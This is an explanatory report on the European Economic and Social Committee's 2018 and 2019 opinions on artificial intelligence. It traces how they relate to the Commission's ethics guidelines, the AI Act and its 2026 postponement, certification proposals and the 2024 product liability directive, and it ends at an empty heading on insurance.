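# The European Economic and Social Committee's opinions on "Artificial Intelligence for Europe" (2018) and "Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence" (2019)

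## The Committee, the two Commission papers and how the opinions were adopted

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, "the Committee") is an advisory body of the European Union. Its members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups, and they write opinions on EU laws and policies. The Committee adopted opinions on artificial intelligence (AI) in September 2018 and October 2019, each in response to a policy paper from the European Commission, the institution that proposes EU laws. The Commission was then relying on investment, training, existing legislation and voluntary ethics guidelines. The Committee supported most of this but also wanted binding rules. In its summary of the 2018 opinion, *Artificial intelligence for Europe (communication)*, it calls for a "clear, harmonised and mandatory legal framework". The EU adopted a binding law on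 AI, the AI Act, in 2024.

### The Committee and its powers

The 1957 Treaty of Rome established the Committee. National governments nominate its members, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from those governments, appoints them for renewable five-year terms. The European Commission's *Relations with Consultative Committees* gives their number as 329. They sit in three groups. Group I represents employers, Group II represents workers, and Group III represents the rest of organised civil society, such as farmers, consumers, the professions and non-governmental organisations.

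A member called the rapporteur drafts each opinion, working in a study group with equal numbers from all three groups. The rapporteur takes the draft to one of six thematic sections and then presents it to the plenary, which meets nine times a year and decides by simple majority. Members look for a text with the broadest possible support across the three groups, an approach they call "dynamic compromise". *The EU's advisory bodies* (2026), an audit by the European Court of Auditors, gives the most detailed recent account of this procedure. It covers how the Committee and its regional counterpart, the Committee of the Regions, produced 1,372 opinions between 2019 and 2024.

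Under Article 304 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the other institutions must consult the Committee on proposed laws in some policy fields and may consult it in other cases. The Committee can also issue opinions on its own initiative. The auditors count a request as mandatory only if the Treaty article on which a proposal is based names the Committee. Both AI papers were communications, in which the Commission announces plans without creating legal obligations. Neither proposed a law, so both consultations were optional by the auditors' definition.

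The EU institutions must consult the Committee in some cases, but Parliament and the Council "retain discretion on how they address" its advice, according to the European Court of Auditors. Munta similarly wrote in *Europski gospodarski i socijalni odbor*, a 2017 study from the University of Zagreb, that EU institutions in general have to take note of an opinion but need not accept any part of it.

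### The strategy of 2018 and the ethics paper of 2019

The Commission published its AI strategy, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), on 25 April 2018. The heads of state and government had asked for a European approach to AI the previous October, and two weeks before publication 24 member states and Norway had agreed to work together on the subject. The strategy has three aims:

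- to raise the EU's technological and industrial capacity and spread the use of AI in business and government, through investment in research and better access to data;
- to prepare for social and economic change by modernising education and training and adapting labour market policy and social protection;
- to ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework" in line with the EU's values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

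Under the last of these, the Commission promised guidance on the existing product liability rules, an analysis of new legal challenges, and ethics guidelines, none of which was a new law. Interested parties could comment on the guidelines through a forum called the European AI Alliance.

To write the guidelines the Commission appointed a high-level expert group in June 2018, with members from a wide range of stakeholders. The experts published a draft in December, received comments from 511 organisations, companies, research institutes and individuals, and delivered a revised text in March 2019. The Commission gave it political backing on 8 April 2019 in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). For the experts, trustworthy AI complies with the law, respects ethical principles and is technically robust. From this they derived seven requirements:

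- **Human agency and oversight.** People keep their autonomy and can supervise the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety.** The system copes with errors and attacks, and there is a fallback plan if it fails.
- **Privacy and data governance.** People control their own data, and developers check the quality and integrity of the data sets they use.
- **Transparency.** Developers document how the system reaches its decisions, explain them as far as possible, and let users know that they are dealing with AI.
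- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Developers tackle bias from the start and make the system accessible to people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being.** Developers and users consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment.
- **Accountability.** Auditors can examine the system, and people who suffer unjust harm can obtain redress.

The experts added an assessment list that organisations can use to check whether their systems meet the seven requirements. How strictly the requirements applied was to depend on what was at stake. For example, the Commission said that software that could suggest an unsuitable book needs less supervision than software that could misdiagnose cancer.

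The European Commission supported the requirements and encouraged developers, suppliers and users to apply them. It said that the guidelines "do not create any new legal obligations", but that existing laws on safety, data protection and the environment already covered some of the requirements. A pilot phase would test whether the checklist worked in practice. From June 2019 anyone could try it and send in comments, and the experts would review it in more detail with companies and public bodies. The Commission planned to evaluate the comments by the end of 2019, the experts would revise the guidelines in early 2020, and the Commission would then decide on next steps. When the Committee adopted its second opinion at the end of October 2019, the comment period was therefore still running and the question of legislation was open.

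### Human-in-command: the opinion of May 2017

The Committee had taken a position on AI before either Commission paper existed. It adopted an own-initiative opinion on 31 May 2017 and published it in the EU's Official Journal that August (EESC (2017) is the library record). The rapporteur was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Workers' Group. The opinion covered eleven areas of concern, including safety, privacy, labour, warfare and superintelligence. According to the accompanying press release, the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Committee wanted a European code of ethics for AI and a European infrastructure for developing it, with open-source learning environments and high-quality data sets, possibly combined with a certificate or label. Muller compared the norms and standards she had in mind with those for food and household appliances.

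She also asked for a "human-in-command approach", in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". By control she meant that people should be technically able to intervene and should also decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which jobs, kinds of care and medical decisions to hand over to it.

Two years later the term turned up in the Commission's ethics paper. Footnote 13 of that paper defines three forms of human oversight:

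- *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system. The Commission remarked that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
- *Human-on-the-loop* means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor its operation.
- *Human-in-command* means the capability "to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in a given situation. People may decide against using it at all, may set how much discretion its users keep, and may make sure that someone can override its decisions.

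Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. With a human in the loop, a nurse confirms every ranking. With a human on the loop, doctors help design the software and watch its results, but rankings take effect without anyone's approval. Human-in-command is about what the hospital decides beforehand: whether to let software rank patients, on which wards, and how far staff may depart from its results.

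The European Commission presented the three as alternative ways to achieve oversight, under the first of the seven requirements. Muller had proposed human-in-command as the principle for AI policy as a whole, so the term had a narrower role in the Commission's paper than in the Committee's. The footnote gives no source for the term and doesn't specify who the human is. A hospital's management can be fully in command of the ranking software without giving the nurses any say, which helps to explain why the Committee kept asking for workers to be consulted as well as for human control.

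### Rapporteurs, dates and votes

The Committee's section for the single market, production and consumption handled both opinions. The dates and votes below come from the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja dla Europy* (2018), the Polish edition of the 2018 opinion, and its *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019).

| | 2018 opinion | 2019 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Rapporteur | Giuseppe Guerini, with Gonçalo Lobo Xavier as co-rapporteur | Franca Salis-Madinier |
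| Request from the Commission | 12 July 2018 | 3 June 2019 |
| Adoption in the section | 4 September 2018 | 18 October 2019 |
| Adoption in plenary | 19 September 2018 | 30 October 2019 |
| For / against / abstentions | 199 / 1 / 2 | 198 / 1 / 4 |

The first opinion took 69 days from the Commission's request to the plenary vote, and the second took 149. The auditors calculated that requested opinions took an average of 97 days in 2019, counting from assignment. Salis-Madinier, a French member of the Workers' Group, had already been rapporteur for a separate own-initiative opinion on AI and work, which the Committee also adopted in September 2018.

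In October 2019 the Committee's Bureau, which coordinates its work, placed her text with five others under the heading "to be put straight to the vote". The plenary agenda, EESC (2019), has a separate heading for opinions to be discussed. Any disagreement came earlier, in the study group and the section. The opinion has an annex, a supplementary opinion on AI in the car industry by the Consultative Commission on Industrial Change, a body within the Committee, with Ulrich Samm as rapporteur and Monika Sitárová Hrušecká as co-rapporteur.

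Each opinion received only one vote against, which is remarkable for texts that ask for binding rules and for the consultation of workers. This suggests that the employers' representatives had no strong objection to either. But the Committee's procedure aims at near-unanimity, and Munta noted that the search for consensus has the unwanted effect of diluting positions to the lowest common denominator. The votes are therefore better evidence that almost all members found the wording acceptable than that all three groups wanted the same law.

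### How much such opinions change

The Committee has rated its influence on the AI strategy highly. In March 2018, before the strategy came out, Muller welcomed the Commission's plan for an expert group as fully taking up the requests of the 2017 opinion, according to EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy*. In a June press release, available as Wired-Gov's *The EU cannot forget its values while developing artificial intelligence*, the Committee said the finished strategy "mirrors, to a very large extent" its proposals of the year before. In the 2018 opinion, it said more mildly that the Commission had included many of its earlier suggestions. By October 2019 it claimed still less. It was pleased that the Commission had taken up "some of the principles" it had raised, but regretted the lack of specific measures on consumer rights,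 system security and liability.

The Committee had asked for a code of ethics and a check of existing laws, and the Commission announced ethics guidelines and a review of liability rules. This overlap is weak evidence that the Committee influenced the Commission, because others were asking for similar things. The Commission named the European Parliament's "wide-ranging recommendations" on robotics and the October 2017 request from heads of state and government, who had insisted on high ethical standards. It had also singled out AI in its own review of digital policy in May 2017, the month the Committee adopted its opinion. The strategy's account of its origins mentions the Committee's opinion in half a sentence and a shared footnote.

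In *Consultative Committees in the European Union*, Panke, Hönnige and Gollub (2015) studied how the EU's two advisory committees can affect legislation without having a vote. They treated the committees as senders and the lawmakers as receivers, and tested the resulting hypotheses with surveys, interviews, a quantitative analysis and three case studies on other subjects: the European citizens' initiative, the opening of postal services to competition, and the European grouping of territorial cooperation. They found that the committees sometimes got their opinions heard, provided that they had the capacity and incentive to make their case and that the lawmakers' preferences left room for it.

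Hönnige and Panke (2016) studied whether lawmakers know what the committees propose. Using the citizens' initiative and postal services as cases, they found that awareness was rather limited, since members of the EU's legislative bodies do not always read the opinions. Awareness rose when the committees promoted their views early, through seminars, hearings and additional material, instead of just submitting the text. Munta concluded that the Committee puts only a little of its effort into changing final legislation and works more as a bridge between civil society and the EU.

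These studies deal mainly with laws before Parliament and the Council, whereas the AI opinions went to the Commission about its own policy papers, so the studies' findings apply only partly here. They still suggest that the 2017 opinion was the most likely of the three to have affected the Commission's early plans. It came out eleven months before the strategy, when the Commission was still forming its approach, and the Committee promoted it, including in a plenary debate with Andrus Ansip, the Commission's vice-president for the digital single market. The 2018 and 2019 opinions commented on papers already published, so they could only affect later work.

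The European Court of Auditors also tried a more direct test. It took ten of the Committee's opinions on proposed laws and used AI tools to compare the Commission's proposal, the Committee's suggested changes and the law as adopted. It found possible correlations in nine cases. In one, on the protected names of regional foods and drinks, the Committee had opposed a proposed definition, and the final regulation does not contain it. The auditors added that such a comparison cannot by itself establish cause and effect. The Brussels Times' *Advisory bodies accept audit recommendations to influence EU's decision-making* quotes the audit team as saying, more firmly, that "the committees do influence legislation". The Committee has no systematic figures of its own on this influence. Its only publication on the subject is a "success stories" report on 11 opinions, compared with the 1,015 it adopted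 from 2019 to 2024. The auditors want it to start measuring the legislative uptake of its opinions by December 2027.

Every quarter the Commission sends the Committee a written follow-up that summarises how it has responded to or acted on the Committee's opinions. Readers can therefore compare the Committee's demands with the Commission's official answers. However, the answers are the Commission's account of its own conduct, and where it reports that it is already doing what the Committee asked, the opinion may have had no influence.

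## From voluntary ethics guidelines to binding rules

In 2018 the European Commission thought it might need new legislation on AI later. It wrote in its strategy that the EU already had a "strong and balanced regulatory framework", pointing to its rules on data protection, safety and product liability. Ethics guidelines would come first, and self-regulation could supply "a first set of benchmarks" for judging new uses of AI. The Commission accepted that public authorities had to keep the law in line with fundamental rights, but it promised to review existing legislation only "if necessary". Any new proposal would also be subject to the Innovation Principle, a set of tools and guidelines for keeping the Commission's initiatives friendly to innovation.

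### The demand of 2018

The EESC wanted the Commission and the member states to write the ethics guidelines together, with all the relevant public and private stakeholders. In paragraph 2.7 of the 2018 opinion, it also asked for a harmonised legal framework at the same time as the guidelines, in line with the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the EU treaties. In paragraph 1.6, it asked the EU to make the framework mandatory and to update existing laws, especially those on producers' liability and consumer protection.

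The new framework was to contain detailed rules on the risks of machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. The risks the Committee listed were opaque markets, a lack of competition, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, and threats to cybersecurity and product safety. It wanted particularly strict safeguards for AI systems that collect data automatically while people use their computers and other devices.

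The seven requirements that the expert group published the following year include some of these risks, but not competition. A developer could hardly address competition with a checklist, since it depends on whether other firms can get the data and money they need. The Committee also named older laws that might need changes, including those on online advertising, contract terms, guarantees, insurance and price indications. It was vague about enforcement, and its conclusions mention neither a supervisory authority nor penalties.

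The European Committee of the Regions (2019) also noted, in its own opinion on the strategy, that legislative proposals at European level were urgently needed. The EESC (2019) was more restrained in a two-page position paper of January 2019. It called for a "detailed evaluation" of EU law in six areas and for EU leadership on "clear global policy frameworks", but did not repeat that the rules should be mandatory.

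### The demand of 2019

By October 2019 the guidelines existed, and the EESC set out what it thought they lacked in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence (Communication)*. It now wanted the EU to work out, with all stakeholders, which problems suit codes of ethics, self-regulation and voluntary commitments, and which need legislation backed by oversight and penalties. This is the first point in the opinion's summary.

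The second opinion is thus firmer than the first on enforcement but arguably softer on scope, because it openly leaves part of the field to voluntary codes. The Committee did not specify which issues need binding rules and which can be left to codes. It did complain that the Commission had proposed no specific measures on consumer rights, system security and liability, which suggests it thought guidelines were not enough in those three areas. Its comments on the expert group's requirements suggest several more.

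The Committee supported the Commission on human agency and oversight, and recalled that it had called for a human-in-command approach in earlier opinions. It added that people must always "retain the freedom to decide differently from the AI system". For instance, a bank clerk who disagreed with an AI system's low credit score for an applicant would have to be free to approve the loan.

The Committee was more critical on **technical robustness and safety**. It said the Commission "pays scant attention" to forecasting, preventing and prohibiting the malicious use of AI. It drew on a 2018 report by researchers that warned of three kinds of threat. Attackers could use AI for hacking or corrupt the data a system learns from. They could take over self-driving cars, drones and automatic weapons. They could also use AI for mass data collection, targeted propaganda and manipulated video. The Committee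 wanted researchers, engineers and public authorities to work together against these risks, and it wanted the EU to regulate the sale of products with malicious intent. This is a strong point in favour of legislation, because someone building a tool for fraud will ignore a checklist for trustworthy AI, even if it helps well-meaning developers.

On **privacy and data governance**, the Commission had written that access to data should be "adequately governed and controlled". The Committee wanted to go "further than general statements". It gave the example of cars, which send large amounts of data to their manufacturers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already required connected products to protect privacy by design, yet drivers had little or no information about these transfers and no control over them. The Committee urged the Commission to review the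 GDPR frequently as technology developed. The annex on the car industry asked for rules on access to vehicle data as soon as possible, given the interest of companies such as Google.

On transparency, the Committee cared more about the logic behind a system's decisions than about its inner mechanisms. Where nobody can explain that logic, as with deep learning, it wanted users to be told at least about the system's limits and risks. It agreed with the Commission that people, including patients, must know when they are dealing with AI, and wanted the same for any product with AI built in. The Committee also noted that many supposedly automatic services depend on large amounts of human work that customers never see, and it wanted companies to disclose this work. The Commission had not mentioned the problem, and its rule would not require a company to tell customers that contractors listen to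 recordings of their conversations with a phone assistant.

On diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, the opinion deals mainly with profiling, for example of job applicants and prospective tenants. EU equality law already covered such cases, but the Committee thought it needed adapting and perhaps stronger enforcement. Member states already had equality bodies under two EU directives, and the Committee wanted these to monitor AI systems for direct and indirect discrimination. Existing public bodies would then have overseen at least one of the seven requirements.

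The Commission had proposed no specific way of linking AI to climate policy. In its comments on societal and environmental well-being, the Committee pointed to possible savings of greenhouse gases in industry, transport, energy, construction and agriculture. It also linked anxiety, aggression and sleeplessness in children to social networks, games and video services that use endless recommendations, reminders and notifications to keep people online for as long as possible and collect more data about them. The Committee said that the EU must prevent these effects, but it cited only one report on the harm to children, from the 5Rights Foundation, which is little evidence for such a large demand.

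The seventh requirement, accountability, led the Committee to its proposals on certification and liability.

The Committee also wanted the EU to use the G7, the G20 and bilateral talks to work towards an international agreement on trustworthy AI, which would develop common standards and regularly check whether they were still relevant. The nearest equivalent since then is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The EU has signed it. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but sets no technical standards.

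### Guidelines or law?

The best argument for starting with guidelines is that in 2018 nobody knew what a law on AI would have to cover. Companies can try out guidelines and experts can rewrite them within months, as the Commission planned to do with the assessment list. A law takes years and can be out of date before it applies. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, for example, had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, explains that Parliament and the Council added one later.

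The Committee's Employers' Group later argued that the EU should use the potential of AI at work within the existing legal framework, according to BIA's *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and makes excessive demands on high-risk systems.

Voluntary guidelines depend on the goodwill of the companies that build and sell AI. The Committee's annex on the car industry says that big data companies and carmakers "have a mixed record on transparency, compliance and co-operation". Under the guidelines, such companies would assess themselves, and no authority could fine them for a poor result or for not using the checklist. Companies that followed the guidelines would also bear costs that competitors could avoid by ignoring them.

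The Commission's remaining safeguard was existing law, which it later decided was not enough. On its current page about the *AI Act*, the Commission says that existing legislation is "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". It gives the example of someone applying for a job or a public benefit. Since it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, it may be hard to establish whether the applicant was unfairly disadvantaged, and equality law is of little use to people who can't show how a decision was made.

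The argument for guidelines is mainly about timing and detail, and the argument for law is mainly about enforcement, so both can be right. The Committee's idea of sorting the problems first allowed for both guidelines and law.

### From the White Paper to the AI Act

The Commission replied to the 2019 opinion in writing, then responded with policy in February 2020, when it published a White Paper for consultation that proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI. The Committee can claim only limited credit for this, because in July 2019, three months before the opinion, Ursula von der Leyen had already promised legislation on AI as she was about to become Commission president.

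The Commission's White Paper would generally have treated an AI application as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky. In *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the opinion it adopted in 2020, the EESC objected to this and asked for a list of characteristics that make an application high-risk "irrespective of the sector". It also wanted the Commission to consider the full range of fundamental rights, and it called for a ban on the widespread use of biometric recognition to watch or track people or to assess their behaviour and emotions.

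The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In an opinion that September, the Committee asked for the proposed ban on social scoring by public authorities to cover private organisations as well, and the final text does cover them. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk:

- It prohibits nine practices outright, among them social scoring, harmful manipulation and the recognition of emotions at work and in schools.
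- High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is on a list in Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring.
- Some other systems, such as chatbots, only have to meet transparency rules.
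- The Act leaves all remaining systems, which are the great majority, largely alone.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The Committee returned to the subject in October 2024. In a reply published by the EESC, the Commission said it particularly shared the Committee's view that it is important to address the risks of these models.

The Committee got part of what it wanted on biometric recognition. The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, and bans using biometric data to sort people by certain protected characteristics. It classifies most other remote identification and emotion recognition as high-risk, which means they are legal under conditions.

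| What the Committee raised in 2019 | EU law at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Freedom to decide differently from the system | Article 14 of the AI Act: the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or override its output |
| Malicious use | Bans on harmful manipulation and on AI that generates child abuse material or intimate images without consent; providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55); military uses fall outside the Act |
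| Control of data and review of the GDPR | The Data Act gives users of connected products, including cars, access to the data these generate; the Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR |
| Explanation, and disclosure of AI | Article 86: a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems; Article 50: people must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Disclosure of hidden human work | No rule in the AI Act |
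| Equality bodies to monitor AI | Article 77: bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents on high-risk systems |
| Climate | Mainly voluntary codes (Article 95) |
| Designs that keep users online | No specific rule in the AI Act; the ban on manipulation requires significant harm |

The Act mostly follows the model of product safety law, and the Committee's demands did well where they fitted that model, as with override functions and documentation, which a provider can supply with a system. Its demands about the business models and working conditions behind a service did not fit, and they are largely missing from the Act. The review of the GDPR may not give consumers the greater control over their data that the Committee wanted. The consumer organisation BEUC warns in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) that the proposed changes would let companies train AI on personal data without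 asking for consent, and would make it harder for people to find out how companies use their data. The Commission says its amendments will make the GDPR more predictable and keep protection high.

The Committee approves of the Act overall. In a January 2026 opinion, the EESC (2026) praised the Commission's AI uptake strategy for following the Act's "human-centric approach". Members adopted the opinion by 212 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

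### The postponement of 2026

The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, except for the ninth, on intimate images and child abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The duties for the Annex III systems were due to start the same day, but the EU had decided five weeks earlier to postpone them.

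The main reason was a lack of harmonised standards. These are technical specifications that turn a general legal requirement, such as adequate data quality, into something an engineer can check. A system that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament.

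The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Parliament approved the amending regulation on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records the final adoption on 29 June. The duties for systems in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment also exempts machinery from the Act's stricter requirements and leaves it to sector-specific rules.

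In March 2026, while the proposal was still under negotiation, the Committee supported a delay. The EESC's *Digital Omnibus* recommended tying the dates for high-risk systems to the availability of the standards and the capacity of notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess certain products before sale. The Committee also wanted national authorities to be able to see when a provider has decided its own system is not high-risk.

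In its reply, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission agreed that the delay was meant to align the duties with the standards, but insisted that it "must remain clearly limited in time". Otherwise, rules central to trustworthy AI might be delayed indefinitely. The Commission also resisted a simplified approach for AI that companies use internally. It said that most such uses were unregulated anyway, and that recruitment software should count as high-risk wherever a company uses it.

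In 2018 the Committee pressed for mandatory rules and the Commission preferred to wait, but by 2026 their positions had in a sense reversed. The Committee's later position is still defensible, because companies can hardly follow a rule, or authorities enforce it, if nobody has settled what compliance means in practice. But the Commission's objection seems stronger, because a start date tied to the standards depends on CEN and CENELEC, which write them and had already missed two deadlines.

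BEUC criticises the amendment because the delay leaves consumers without protection in areas such as hiring, credit and insurance. It also warns that removing machinery could open a gap, because the sector's own rules were not written with AI in mind. Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time, since the excessive demands remain. By October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If these are not ready by December 2027, companies will have to comply without them or the EU will have to change the dates again.

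## Testing, certificates and liability

The AI Act governs how companies build and supervise certain AI systems, but it does not say who must compensate a person whom such a system has harmed. The Committee treated this as a problem of its own in 2019. Its reasoning comes largely from the annex on the car industry, which the Consultative Commission on Industrial Change adopted four weeks before the plenary vote. As the EESC presented it in the opinion and the annex, the argument has four steps:

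1. Nobody can explain the decisions of a complex machine learning system in simple terms, and developers regularly update such systems.
2. Overseeing a system and explaining its decisions may therefore not be enough to establish who is responsible for a failure.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible, because responsibility is "linked to intentionality and personality and cannot be transferred to machines".
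4. The law must therefore make a person or a company responsible.

Only a legal rule can settle who is liable, even when engineers can explain a decision completely. If they find that a car failed to brake because a dirty camera missed a pedestrian, they know why the accident happened, but not whether the carmaker, the camera's supplier or the owner who never cleaned it should pay.

The point about intentionality is weaker. Companies don't have intentions in the way people do, but the law still treats them as persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons". The EESC gave a better reason against this in its position paper of January 2019, arguing that legal personality for AI would weaken the preventive effect of liability law and create moral hazard, where people take more risks because someone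 else bears the cost. If the car owed the compensation, its manufacturer would have less reason to make it safe.

### Driverless cars

The annex supports driver-assistance technology because it reduces deaths. It warns that the extra features make cars more expensive and driving more complicated, so some drivers switch them off. It suggests that carmakers and municipalities offer training.

It set much stricter requirements for driverless cars, which would have to be "almost 100% secure" and meet the same safety standards as trains and aircraft. Companies should test them under the strictest conditions possible, even if this let competitors outside the EU move faster. According to the annex, the technology was already "quite mature", but driverless cars would have to share the road with ordinary ones, so a first step could be to allow them only on motorways. They would succeed only if authorities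 redesigned parts of the road system and upgraded networks such as 5G. The members could find no estimate of the full cost of converting existing motorways, and they advised great caution about public commitments.

The safety standard is debatable, because a driverless car that caused half as many deaths as human drivers would save many lives and still fall well short of it. According to the annex, strict testing would win public acceptance and produce better cars in the long run. This is plausible, but the annex did not compare these benefits with the deaths that a delay might cause.

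### A certificate for trustworthy companies

The annex also proposed a "European Trusted-AI Business Certificate", based on the final ethics guidelines, so that people would rely on trustworthy companies and professionals "rather than on trustworthy algorithms". The main opinion adopted the idea with small changes. The certificate would go to companies that comply with all the rules and would be based partly on the expert group's assessment list. This was a change for the Committee, which in January 2019 had still wanted European certification and labels for AI systems.

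Certifying companies makes sense because a system may change with every update, while the company behind it can keep records, take out insurance and answer in court. Similarly, few patients can judge a treatment, but they can check that their doctor has a licence.

A company with a business certificate can still sell a faulty AI system. The expert group wrote its checklist for individual systems rather than companies, and it covers matters such as human oversight and data quality, which may differ widely between two products of the same company. If a bank uses thirty AI systems, a certifier could check all thirty, but the business certificate would then add little to thirty product certificates. If the certifier checked only a few, customers would learn little about the others. The Committee did not specify whether every system should be checked, who would issue the certificate or when a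 company would lose it.

The Committee separately asked for product testing, which fills part of this gap. In the annex, it called for standard EU procedures to find the limits of a machine learning system, including bias, discrimination and a lack of robustness. It also wanted formal verification or evaluation of any system that acts autonomously in the physical world. Such tests could catch a bad product from a good company, but they only find the faults that testers look for, and the next update can make the results obsolete. The Committee conceded that standard tests for machine learning were still a technical challenge and asked the EU to help develop them through Horizon Europe, its research programme.

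### Who should do the checking?

In paragraph 5.8 of the 2018 opinion, the EESC wanted public bodies or independent organisations to audit algorithms. It also wanted the authorities that monitor the market to have the expertise and powers to protect fair competition, consumers and workers, and it called on companies to introduce effective controls on how AI uses data. BEUC's *Automated decision making and artificial intelligence* (2018) makes very similar demands, so the Committee may have taken them from the consumer movement.

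The 2019 opinion is less strict on this point. It calls for test procedures that would let companies vouch for the reliability and safety of their AI systems, which leaves room for companies to test their own products. In another opinion, the EESC (2021) asked developers and users of AI for "regular audits and testing", again without requiring outside assessors. But in its September 2021 comments on the proposed AI Act, the Committee asked for independent assessment of every high-risk system.

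The Act requires less than that. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers do the assessment themselves. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, take part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Authorities can demand documentation and, as a last resort, source code, but they have no general duty to audit each system. These duties will start on the postponed dates.

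The Act handles updates better than the Committee's proposal did. A provider that substantially modifies a system must assess it again. If the system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. Driverless cars largely fall outside this procedure because national authorities approve them under EU vehicle law.

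The EU did not introduce the business certificate the Committee had proposed. The expert group published its final assessment list in July 2020 as a self-assessment tool for AI systems. The nearest equivalent to the Committee's certificate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and companies can have a certification body check that they meet them. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. A well-managed company can still make a bad product, which is the main weakness of the Committee's idea and of both these sets of requirements, but the Act also requires an assessment of each high-risk system.

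The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which providers may follow to show that they comply with the Act, also deals with responsibility inside companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the relevant commitment, under which providers must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This may help an authority find out who neglected a risk, but it gives victims no claim to compensation.

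### An accident that nobody can explain

The main EU law on compensation for faulty products in 2019 was the Product Liability Directive of 1985. It makes producers strictly liable, which means they must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not at fault. In 2018 the Committee praised a Commission staff paper that had examined case studies and listed the laws needing closer review. A year later it asked for liability rules adapted to products with digital content and to consumer services. The annex went further and called for specific rules on autonomous systems within the directive, and for a "standard liability" for cases in which nobody can trace how a faulty decision came about.

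In a hypothetical case, a driverless car turns across a cycle lane and injures a cyclist. The sensors worked and the records are complete, but the engineers cannot find out why the software made the car turn.

Under the 1985 directive, the cyclist must prove the injury, a defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer might reply that an unexplained turn does not prove a defect. The annex's standard liability would spare the cyclist this dispute, because the "humans or companies in charge" would be responsible. This could mean the carmaker, the software developer or the fleet operator, and the annex does not specify which.

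The EU replaced the old law with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Claimants must still prove the same three things, as Chambers' *Defective by design* explains, but the court can help them. If the cyclist presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the cyclist only has to show that a defect, or its causal link with the injury, is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

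| | 1985 directive | The Committee's proposals of 2019 | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The producer | A person or company in charge | The manufacturer; also the developer of defective software in the car |
| Proof of a defect | The cyclist must prove it | Not specified for untraceable decisions | The court can presume it |
| The company's evidence | No EU rule on disclosure | Not specified | The court can order disclosure |
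| A defect that comes with a later update | The producer may escape liability | Not specified | The manufacturer is liable if it controls the update |

The new directive probably gives the cyclist what the annex intended, though in a different way. The court only needs to know that a safe car would not have turned, even if it cannot tell why this one did. But a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law excludes this defence. Carmakers may well try this defence when even their own engineers cannot explain why the car acted as it did.

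The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. If the car was already on the road by then, the 1985 rules will still govern the cyclist's claim.

### Insurance

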